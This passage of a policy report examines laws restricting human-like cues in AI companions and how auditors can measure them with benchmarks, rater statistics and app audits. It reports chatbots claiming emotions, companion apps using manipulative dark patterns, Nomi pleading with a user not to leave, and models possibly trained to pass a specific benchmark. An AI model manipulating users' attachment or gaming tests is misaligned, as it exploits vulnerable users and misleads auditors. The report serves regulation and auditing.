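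Later cases suggest courts will judge such laws provision by provision. In September 2025 a federal appeals court left most of California's law on addictive social media feeds in force while it was being challenged, but blocked a rule about showing "like" counts. In October 2026 at least eight states sued OpenAI. According to ABC News, they accuse the company of breaking consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults. Gioino reports that Arizona alleges ChatGPT pushes teenagers to share personal information. These lawsuits could show how much a state can do under ordinary consumer law before it needs a list of banned cues.

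### Alternatives to a list of banned cues

A regulator could require human-like features to be off by default for adults as well, and let them turn each one on. Like the off switch in the proposed Digital Fairness Act, this would suit general-purpose assistants better than companions, whose users would turn everything on right away. It would work better with some limits on what users can turn on, such as excluding features that make it harder to leave.

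Several legal scholars prefer a duty of loyalty. Jack Balkin of Yale proposed treating some technology companies as "information fiduciaries", with duties like those of doctors and lawyers towards the people who confide in them. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog developed a related duty for privacy law that would bar companies from using people's data or designing products in ways that conflict with the best interests of those who trust them. North Carolina's proposed SB 624 would apply such a duty to chatbots.

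Under a duty of loyalty, a companion could remember a user's bereavement to comfort him, but not to choose the best moment to sell him an upgrade. New York's clause (f) would treat both uses alike for minors and allow both for adults who have passed the age check. A duty of loyalty could also cover new tactics that no list mentions, including the curiosity hook.

Lina Khan and David Pozen have criticised Balkin's idea, arguing that a company whose profits depend on people's attention can't be loyal to both users and shareholders. A statute could require companies to put users first, but it would not settle what is best for users. In the British trial, people felt slightly better straight after talking to a friendly model and sadder when the conversations ended. A judge would have to decide which effect mattered more, perhaps years after the company had designed the product. A short list of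 banned tactics, backed by a duty of loyalty, would give companies more certainty than the duty alone.

The Chinese scholars Dong and Wang (2026) propose narrower targeting in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*. They criticise the Interim Measures for unclear definitions and for identifying vulnerable groups by a single criterion. They want a general definition backed by a list of examples, separate duties for direct and indirect providers, advance risk assessment, and rules that take a user's mental state into account.

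Restricting cues based on users' mental state would protect people not covered by an age limit, such as a grieving 40-year-old. But a company can usually learn a user's mental state only by analysing private conversations, and an error could cut someone off from an AI companion at a bad time. Letting users ask for extra protection would avoid the surveillance, although people in a crisis may not think to ask.

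Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compares China's draft with earlier laws in New York and California. She writes that US law leaves the relationship with an AI to the user's choice and intervenes only to prevent extremes such as suicide, while China treats users as vulnerable and protects their social relationships. S9051B doesn't fit her description of US law, because New York now regulates minors' relationships with AI directly, and in more detail than China does.

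## Checking whether a product uses a restricted cue

From January, New York's attorney general will have to decide whether a chatbot's replies to minors suggest that it has human emotions. Developers will want to check this before the attorney general does, and both will need an audit. The auditor turns the legal clause into observable behaviours, writes test conversations, has people and a model score the replies, measures how well the scorers agree, and sets a threshold for action. Researchers have built tools for most of these steps, though not for New York's law.

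### Turning a clause into questions

The phrase "suggests that it has human emotions" is too loose to score. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's benchmark AnthroBench, which breaks human-like talk into 14 behaviours and defines each one. It defines emotions as "strong feelings resulting from one's circumstances, mood, or relationships with others". The scorer reads one exchange, takes it at face value, and answers yes or no to whether the chatbot claims to have such feelings itself. "I was so nervous on my first day" counts, but "That must have hurt" doesn't, because it is about the user.

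Other tools use different criteria. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a reply indicates that the chatbot is a person or anything else other than a chatbot. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) rates replies as low, medium or high on traits that reinforce companionship. It separately rates traits that maintain boundaries, such as referring the user to other people, so a reply can score high on both.

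Polite phrases are the hardest to classify. "I'm happy to help" doesn't express a strong feeling, so it shouldn't count under AnthroBench's definition, but New York's clause doesn't require the emotion to be strong. Kaffee and colleagues publish sample replies that include harder cases. When a user says the chatbot is the only one who truly understands them, Claude replies that it is "genuinely glad I can be helpful". Gemma-3 first replies that it doesn't experience things as humans do, then adds that the message "really brightens my day (in a manner of speaking!)".

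An auditor should settle such cases before testing by deciding which replies to class as clear claims ("I missed you"), stock courtesies ("happy to help"), or neither. If the report gives separate totals for claims and courtesies, nobody has to repeat the test when the attorney general decides whether courtesies count. They probably shouldn't count, because no experiment has linked "happy to help" to attachment, and including it would make serious violations hard to find among thousands of trivial ones.

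### Writing the conversations

AnthroBench starts from 120 questions, such as "What was your favourite thing to do as a child?", and adapts each to eight situations, including planning a trip and coping with burnout. This gives 960 opening messages. A second language model then plays the user until each conversation has five turns, so each chatbot produces 4,800 replies.

Nine of the 14 behaviours first appeared in turns two to five in at least half of the conversations that showed them. DarkBench, with 660 prompts, and INTIMA, with 368, score only the first reply and would miss these cases. A human-like reply also made another one more likely in the next turn. Chatbots showed the most human-like behaviour in conversations about friendship and life coaching, so a developer that tested only trip planning would underestimate how often its product behaves this way.

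Many of these prompts invite the behaviour, so the results don't show how often it occurs in ordinary use. An auditor needs prompts like these to find out what the product can do, and ordinary conversations to estimate how often users see the behaviour.

### Checking the scorers

A model can score hundreds of thousands of replies, but someone has to check it against people, and people often disagree. Ibrahim and colleagues had 37 raters judge 924 exchanges, with three raters for each. The raters agreed on emotions 71% of the time. On explicit references to a relationship with the user, they agreed 96% of the time, which sounds much better but isn't. Hardly any replies contained such a reference, so raters who said "no" almost automatically would have agreed nearly as often. Statisticians correct for this with measures of the form

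agreement beyond chance = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where 0 means no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha both work roughly like this. Alpha was 0.31 for emotions and only 0.10 for relationship references, where chance alone would produce about 95% agreement. The best result, for claims of a personal history, was 0.62. A company facing a penalty could fairly object to a standard that three trained readers apply so differently.

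AnthroBench's three judge models agreed with individual people about as often as people agreed with one another. That is an easy standard to meet because people agreed with one another so little.

| Tool | What it tests | Who scores | Check on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnthroBench | 14 behaviours in 960 five-turn conversations | Three models, by majority; a simple count for "I" and similar words | Human ratings of 924 exchanges; an experiment with 1,101 people |
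| DarkBench | Six dark patterns, including human-like claims and flattery, in 660 single prompts | Three models | Three people labelled 1,680 replies |
| INTIMA | Companionship and boundaries in 368 single prompts based on Reddit posts | One model | Comparison of how far the labels overlap |

In the experiment, 1,101 people talked for 10 to 20 minutes to a version of Gemini instructed to show either many of the behaviours or few. On a five-point scale for human-likeness, they rated the version with many behaviours 4.00 and the other 3.25. So a high AnthroBench score predicts how human a chatbot seems, but because the experiment changed all the behaviours together, it can't show which ones should be banned.

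Newer work gives further reasons to keep people involved. In *Who Is Your Ideal Companion* (2026), a benchmark based on attachment theory, two judge models ranked chatbots almost identically (0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Four people agreed with one another only moderately (0.58), and the correlation between the models' rankings and the people's was 0.55. Judge models that agree with each other may share the same mistakes. The automated check that Anthis and colleagues used found claims of a relationship with the user in 98% of the conversations written to contain them, but "normative claims" in only 56%, so accuracy on one clause is a poor guide to accuracy on another.

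*Beyond Small Talk* (2026) scores replies from human supporters in the same way as replies from chatbots. This comparison could help with a rule against excessive empathy or flattery, where an auditor needs to know what a kind person would have written. It wouldn't help with a ban on claiming emotions, because humans really have them.

### Why most flags can be false

Even a good scorer produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. In an example with invented numbers, an auditor runs 1,000 conversations to test a product against the rule on claiming human emotions, and 2% of them contain a violation. The scorer flags 90% of the violations (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 95% of the clean conversations (its specificity).

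| | Conversations | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real violation | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| No violation | 980 | 49 | 931 |
| Total | 1,000 | 67 | 933 |

Only 18 of the 67 flags (27%) are correct. An enforcer who reported violations in 6.7% of conversations would overstate the true rate more than threefold.

Real scorers can do worse. The agreement figures that Kran and colleagues publish for human-like claims imply that their Gemini judge caught 96% of the replies people had marked, but also flagged about 22% of the others. In the example, that would give about 235 flags, of which 19 would be real violations. Their Claude judge caught only 72% but wrongly flagged about 2%, which would give 34 flags, 14 of them real violations. A larger share of both judges' flags were correct in DarkBench itself because its prompts provoke violations, and people had marked about 27% of the replies.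 A scorer's results on provocative prompts are therefore a poor guide to its results on ordinary conversations.

There is a formula that corrects the flag rate:

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here the formula gives (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85 = 0.02, the right answer. But the estimate is sensitive to small errors in the specificity. If the specificity were 93.3% instead of 95%, a product with no violations would produce the same 67 flags. The formula can help to compare products, but it can't prove a breach.

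It would be better for people to read all 67 flagged conversations. Two reviewers working independently could do this in a day or two, with a lawyer to settle disagreements. Running a second model first would save little time. If its errors were independent of the first model's, about 16 of the 19 remaining flags would be correct, but both models are likely to wrongly flag the same polite phrases.

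Reviewers should also check whether the scorer misses violations. They can do this more efficiently by mixing in conversations with known violations and counting how many the scorer catches than by reading a random sample of the 933 unflagged conversations, because a sample of 200 would usually contain no violations.

The threshold for enforcement depends on the rule. Under a flat ban like New York's, one confirmed claim of emotion may already be a violation, so an enforcer would use the threshold only to decide whom to pursue first. The enforcer might send a warning for isolated cases and seek a penalty when the confirmed rate is clearly above 1%. Finding 18 confirmed cases in 1,000 conversations would just meet that standard, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.1% to 2.8%. If reviewers found no violations in 1,000 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as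 0.3%, or 3,000 conversations a day for a product with a million daily conversations.

### Scores for 100 models

A score can also track the whole market. To measure the rise in relationship-seeking from 2023 to 2025, Kirk and colleagues gave each of 100 models 100 prompts and had GPT-4.1 rate every reply from 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year (95% interval 0.69 to 1.21). The researchers also scored their own steered model this way for comparison. The median 2025 model scored the same as the steered model at a steering strength of 0.28, a little over half the strength that produced the most attachment in their trial.

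This is good evidence of a trend and gives regulators a reason to look more closely at new models, but it isn't evidence that any particular product uses a restricted cue. One model did all the scoring, each prompt got a single reply, and the researchers tested the underlying models rather than the products built on them. A company can change a model's manner with hidden instructions, and Kran and colleagues say they could not test these systematically.

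### An audit of five companion apps

In November 2025, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin tested five companion apps by using them on newly reset phones (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026, *Playing Games with My Heart*). One person followed a script to sign up, use the app for free, buy a subscription and cancel it. Two people then separately reviewed the recording of each session, answered a list of yes-or-no questions about what they saw, and met to compare answers.

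| App | Dark patterns | Instances of anthropomorphism |
|---|---|---|
| Replika | 63 | 51 |
| Linky | 59 | 18 |
| HiWaifu | 53 | 19 |
| Paradot | 51 | 58 |
| Nomi | 50 | 25 |
| Total | 276 | 171 |

The dark patterns include large "subscribe" buttons beside a tiny "X", and claims that a character has "infinite" memory. All five apps had similar numbers of these patterns, but the number of instances of anthropomorphism varied threefold. A ban on human-like cues would therefore leave much of the commercial pressure in these apps in place.

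Of the 171 instances, 84 came from the model's replies and 67 from the app's design, such as Replika's "diary" of what the character did while the user was away, or the job and home city in a Paradot profile. The team could not tell where the other 20 came from. An auditor who tested only the model would have missed at least 39% of the instances.

The counts aren't adjusted for how many screens each app has, so they don't show that Paradot is three times as human-like as HiWaifu. The annotators disagreed about only five instances of anthropomorphism, but they counted their disagreements after discussing their answers, so the figure can't be compared with the agreement between AnthroBench's independent raters. One disagreement was over whether a character that says it is "thinking" about an activity is as human-like as one that expresses an emotion.

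When the tester said they planned to unsubscribe and delete the app, Nomi replied, "Wait, please don't go!" and said it would miss them deeply. Rauh and colleagues acknowledge that this is a single message. It shows that Nomi can behave this way, but an enforcer would need to repeat the test many times to learn how often it does.

### What a test can miss

Five turns are still few for a product that people use for months. The Dublin team could not observe what happens after weeks of shared memories or at higher "relationship levels", which three of the apps award for use. Auditors should keep some test accounts running for at least a month with memory switched on. The team's script already included waits of 4 and 25 hours to see what the app sent to bring the user back.

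Users can also change the result. In simulations by Kirk and colleagues, when a user asked for a different manner, models with written instructions shifted by about as much as four years of the market trend. Linky, HiWaifu and Paradot also offer characters written by other users. A company may argue that it isn't responsible for personas it didn't write, but New York's clause on emotions covers fictional characters, and the company still supplies the replies. An audit should report results separately for the default character, popular user-made characters, and a character the tester has asked to have feelings. These apps show how often people use each character, so testers can easily find the popular ones.

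Updates can make a result obsolete. The AI Accountability Lab published its policy brief, *AI Companions* (2026), in July, eight months after the tests. A regulator should record the date and version of everything it tests, save the full conversations, and require companies to repeat the test after each major update. It should also keep some test conversations secret. Kran and colleagues suggest training models on DarkBench to remove dark patterns, which might improve the models but would also train them to pass that particular test.

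### What company data would add

An outside audit can show that a cue is present, but not why it is there. The policy brief goes too far when it calls the use of known manipulative designs a "sufficient indicator" of the designer's intent, because a team may have copied a feature from a competitor, or a model may have learned during training to plead.

Company records could answer the question. In an A/B test, a company randomly gives some users one version of a product and the rest another version. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 50,000 users see "I missed you" when they return and 50,000 see "Welcome back". After 30 days, 41% of the first group and 40% of the second still use the app. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points, so the "I missed you" greeting almost certainly makes people slightly more likely to keep using the app. Academic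 researchers could rarely detect such a small effect, because they would need nearly 38,000 people per group.

If a greeting brings more users back, that alone doesn't prove the company chose it for that purpose, since people also return to products that help them. The strongest evidence would be a test plan that used retention as the measure of success, followed by a decision to keep the greeting despite no gain in user satisfaction or a rise in complaints. An enforcer should ask for the plan, the results for every version, including the rejected ones, and the messages in which staff made the decision. It should also ask whether the company rewarded the model in training for longer conversations or return visits, because the model could then have learned the greeting without anyone choosing it.

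These records matter most for rules that depend on purpose, such as China's ban on making addiction a goal of the service. New York's ban on claiming emotions applies whatever the company intended, so the records would mainly help the attorney general decide how large a penalty to seek. If a company never ran a test, the regulator can order it to run one, because the company shouldn't benefit from having nothing to hand over.
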